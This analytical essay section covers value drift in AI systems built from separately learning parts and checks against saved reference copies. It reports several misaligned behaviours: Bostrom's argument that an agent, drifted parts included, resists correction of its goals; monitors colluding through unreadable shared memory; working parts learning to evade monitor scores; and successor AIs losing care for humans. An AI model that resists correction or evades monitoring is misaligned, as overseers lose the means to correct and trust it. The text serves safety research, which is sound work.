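A difference between two parts of a system may be an error or a correct response to different users. Lower loss can't show which it is, because each part may do well at its own job. A developer can instead use an approved version of the system as the standard. Unlike people and institutions, a digital system can keep an exact copy of that version.

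### Checking against a saved copy

In the 2004 exchange, Keith Henson argued that distant parts of a machine could clash even if they shared a goal. Suppose two parts, millions of light-years apart, each have to move a galaxy so that the two galaxies don't collide. Working from different data, they might move both galaxies to the same side and cause a collision. Yudkowsky suggested storing a copy of a simple reference mind at each site. Each part would give its copy only the data that both parts have, so both would receive the same overall plan. Each would then use its full local knowledge to carry out the plan. The parts could coordinate without exchanging messages, but they would have to ignore some of what they knew when choosing the plan.

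In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, Shulman (2010) proposed using saved copies to prevent the values of software emulations of human brains from changing. An organization could save one emulation, test copies of it in staged situations, inspect the running software, and then make as many workers from the saved state as it needed. It would delete each copy after a short period of work and replace it with a fresh one, before the copy's experiences could change its loyalties. Shulman applied a similar argument to intelligent software in general in a January 2010 seminar, *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence*.

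Shulman's scheme resembles Federated Averaging without the averaging. The server sends out the same model in every round and discards what the clients learned. Shulman suggested saving new states after a copy had learned something useful, but those states would also need testing.

Hanson (2011), in *Shulman On Superorgs*, doubted that a large mind's values can easily be separated from the rest of it. When parts adapt to different local conditions, their values may change independently, and finding and removing the differences could take a lot of effort. Relying on short-lived copies of one original would also slow innovation. Copies that have adapted to different tasks may be hard to merge, and the copy that is best on average may be much worse at each task than a specialist. Later experiments on merging language models partly support this, since merged models often did worse than the specialists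 on the specialists' own tasks.

In the thread *Robin Hanson on Carl Shulman's recent paper*, one participant thought that if values can't be separated from the rest of a mind, this alone would undermine Shulman's argument. That seems too strong, because a reset restores the whole mind, including its values. Inseparability is a bigger problem for a system whose parts must keep what they learn while their values stay fixed. Another participant expected the parts of a large system to pool their knowledge instead of evolving independently, and thought such a system could tolerate some drift if the dissenting parts were few or weak.

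Bostrom (2012) argues in *The Superintelligent Will* that an advanced system has a reason to prevent changes to its final goals, because it is more likely to achieve them if it still has them later. As exceptions, he notes that an agent might change its goals to make a promise credible, to satisfy others who care what its goals are, or to become the kind of agent it wants to be. It might also drop part of its goals if storing that part takes more resources than it is ever likely to be worth. The argument applies to whatever goals the agent has at the time, so a part of a system whose goals have already drifted would have the same reason to protect its new goals from correction.

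*AGI and Lock-in* (2023) developed these ideas into more detailed checks. Digital error correction can preserve a stored mind almost perfectly, so the remaining risk comes from what the working parts learn. For an important decision, an institution could start several fresh copies of the original mind, brief them in different ways and have them discuss the answer. Less-informed copies could supervise parts that have learned a lot and block actions that looked catastrophic. A majority vote could remove random errors. If nine copies each judge wrongly 10% of the time, independently, the majority is wrong less than once in 1,000 decisions. But if all nine have learned from the same misleading material, they may make the same mistake.

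To distinguish drift from learning, *AGI and Lock-in* gives three warning signs:

- The part's wishes plainly contradict values that the original stated clearly.
- The original, after hearing an accurate summary of the part's reasoning, is confident that the part has broken a rule it never wanted broken.
- The part's judgment depends on something that should be irrelevant by its own standards, such as the order in which it heard the arguments.

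*Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) compared Qwen3 models trained on invented facts with the original model given the relevant fact in its prompt. A developer could make a similar comparison on questions of judgment, between a part of an AI system whose parameters have drifted and the original model. If the original gives the same answer as the part once its prompt includes what the part has learned, new information is enough to explain the change. If they still disagree, the part's values may have shifted.

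Saved copies also weaken the link between rare synchronization and value drift. *AGI and Lock-in* argues that settlements in different galaxies could keep the same values without ever communicating, provided that each started with stable values. They could also carry identical, preset rules for settling differences if they met. The paper argues that this should be feasible, assuming human-level AI and a solution to the alignment problem. Nobody has built such a system, and the federated experiments that find replicas diverging did not check them against saved copies.

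### What the checks can miss

A saved copy has no information about events after it was saved. It needs a briefing to judge a new situation, but a short briefing might leave out what matters, and a long enough one could also change its judgment. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* notes that a working copy could accumulate months of memories, in which later events depend on earlier ones. Testers would find it hard to invent a comparable history. *AGI and Lock-in* acknowledges that a system could behave badly only on inputs that testers may be unable to produce. It suggests supervising a system closely in unprecedented situations and inspecting its internal computations.

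Replicas may also be poor judges of one another's reasoning. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (2026) studied reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can verify. When the tasks were new to the model, the language of its reasoning drifted away from ordinary text. Models trained from the same base on the same task drifted in different directions. The paper concludes that one such model can't necessarily understand another well enough to monitor it. It also proves that training can't limit this drift without limiting the expected reward, so keeping the reasoning readable may reduce performance.

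Slow change can also go unnoticed unless each version is compared with a fixed reference version. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) describes drift that develops over hundreds or thousands of interactions and causes no detectable anomaly at any single step. It cites simulations in which behavior diverged significantly after about 1,000 interactions, but treats this figure as a rough order of magnitude.

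A monitor that shares the working parts' memory may be corrupted by the same bad influence, and if that memory is unreadable, the two could use it to coordinate in secret. Without access to that memory, however, the monitor has less information than the parts it supervises. The working parts must also not learn from the monitor's scores, or they could learn to evade it.

A system might also notice its own drift and regard it as moral progress. *Value drift threat models* describes how this could happen when an AI builds a successor, which builds another, and so on, each with a slightly different idea of what caring for humans means. Useful dispositions, such as building tools and seeking power, survive because the environment rewards them, but care for humans may not survive. A stored copy of the original AI could still object, but this would matter only if the system had to obey the copy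 or someone outside the system could enforce its judgment.

Some of these limits come from using methods designed for models that don't change. In a 2026 conference talk, *In-context learning can mitigate catastrophic forgetting*, Chan notes that many alignment techniques assume a single static base model, and that widespread continual learning would pose major challenges for them.

### Synchronization can spread a bad change

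Keeping the parts' values the same doesn't ensure that the values are good. In the refusal model used earlier, a single parameter $\theta$ determines how often a model refuses one kind of request. Eight replicas start at $\theta=4.6$, where they refuse 99% of the time. Training on one replica's job rewards compliance and lowers its $\theta$ by 1 in every round. The other seven never receive such requests, so their training doesn't change $\theta$. Averaging then lowers the shared value by 1/8 per round. After 40 rounds it is −0.4, and all eight replicas refuse only 40% of the time.

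The replicas are identical after every synchronization, so at those moments only a comparison with the approved version would reveal the change. Without synchronization, seven of the eight would still refuse 99% of the time.

Shared memory can spread a change faster than averaging because the system may not dilute it. A harmful note in a common file reaches every copy that reads it, at full strength. The sequence on continual learning gives shared instruction files for coding agents as an early form of such sharing. Developers who find a misbehaving copy can use the same channels to correct every copy at once, by training the shared model or editing the shared memory. *Implications of Continual Learning for LLM Agents*, which introduces the sequence, therefore recommends updates that people can read and control. But it argues that some kinds of learning probably require changes to the weights,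 so a developer that allowed only text memories might fall behind competitors.

The table applies the evidence to four ways of building a large system from parts that learn separately.

| Design | What keeps the parts alike | What the evidence supports |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen weights with shared memory | The same weights and the same notes | Parameters can't drift, and deleting the memory restores the tested model. Behavior can still change through the notes, and a bad note can affect every part. |
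| Frequent averaging | Regular resets to a common model | Parts trained on similar data stay close in their predictions. Their values probably stay similar too, but few tests have checked this directly. The shared values can still change for every part at once. |
| Rare merging | A common starting model and an occasional merge | Copies fine-tuned on different data can come to take different positions or behave differently. Merging can weaken caution or lose abilities, so each part and the merged model need tests. How large the effect would be in a very large system is unknown. |
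| No merging | A common starting model, plus any checks against a saved copy | Separate training can change values, and nothing in the design reverses the change. Different facts alone need not cause conflict. Saved copies could limit drift in theory, but no long experiment has tested this. |
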